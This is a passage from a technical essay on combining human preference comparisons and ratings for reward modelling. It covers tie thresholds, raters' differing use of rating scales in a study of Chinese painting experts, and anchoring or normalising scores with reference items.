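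Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their reward model's mistakes were less severe than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. The average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.50 for their model and 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. This comparison isn't meaningful as it stands, because the two models' scores have different units and the penalty on thresholds tends to shrink the scores. Dividing each gap by the same model's typical gap would remove the problem. The number of mistakes, 282 compared with 433, doesn't depend on units and is better evidence of an improvement.

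*Ties.* A tie is the simplest grade, with one threshold on each side of zero. If these thresholds are at −0.5 and 0.5, a rater declares a tie 24% of the time when two responses have equal scores, 15% of the time when the gap is 1.5, and 5% of the time when it is 3. The rate of ties therefore helps estimate the size of the gap as well as the threshold. As with noticeable steps, using ties to compare raters assumes that the smallest difference each rater reports matters equally to all of them.

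With ratings, a rater scores every response on one scale, whatever the prompt. If she gives a cooking answer 4 and a tax answer 2, she has compared them without seeing them side by side. But different raters can use the same five numbers differently.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this with 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, split into three panels of five. Each panel judged 50 paintings of one kind, such as landscapes, on five qualities. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 and later compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers took unusual care to give the experts a common scale. Each expert studied reference paintings that illustrated every score level and could look at them again while rating.

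Even so, the experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The panels rated different paintings, which may explain part of the spread but probably not most of it, because each set contained good, medium and poor paintings. If experts who share a profession, a written rubric and a set of examples use the scale so differently, ordinary users' ratings alone don't supply a common scale.

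Raters' habits in using the scale affect any average of their ratings. Suppose one rater gives A a 5 and B a 1, while another gives A a 3 and B a 4. A has the higher average, 4.0 to 2.5. The first rater may care more, or she may give most things a 1 or a 5, and we can't tell which from her two ratings. Standardising the ratings wouldn't settle this, for the same reason that standardising scores wouldn't.

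The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons. But some experts never declared a tie when comparing, while one did so 25.7% of the time, which counts against using ties as a shared unit.

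Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They estimate a latent quality q for each painting from the comparisons, and use paintings on whose ratings the experts nearly agreed as anchors. They then convert quality into a score with the formula

score = 1 + 4·σ(a·q + b),

choosing a and b so that the anchors' scores come close to their average ratings. Two methods of estimating q gave almost the same scores with the anchors, with an average difference of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them. This doesn't show that the anchors are right, since both methods used the same ones. The researchers themselves describe the result as a scale on which the experts agree, not a universal one. It also treats a 4 from the landscape panel as equal to a 4 from another panel, although no painting went to both.

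When raters compare each item with a fixed reference, they don't have to remember what a 4 means. The fixed reference also removes the constant C(x), as before. Using a larger set of references can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. To train an automatic scorer, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model compare 50 paintings with one another, and froze the resulting scores. They then placed each remaining painting by comparing it with 10 of the 50. For about 3,000 paintings, this took roughly 31,000 comparisons, instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair.

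One reference fixes the zero point of a rater's scale, and a second can also fix the unit if we score the worse reference 0 and the better one 1 for every rater. Suppose the gap between the two references is 3.0 on rater 1's original scale and 4.0 on rater 2's. Rater 1's preference for B becomes 1.5/3.0, or 0.50, and rater 2's preference for A becomes 1.7/4.0, or 0.43, so B has the higher sum. If the gap were 3.0 for both raters, A would have the higher sum. The references stay the same while the policy changes, unlike a group's mean and standard deviation, so the raters' weights stay the same too. But the weights are fair only if the difference between the two references matters equally to both raters, which we can't learn from their choices.
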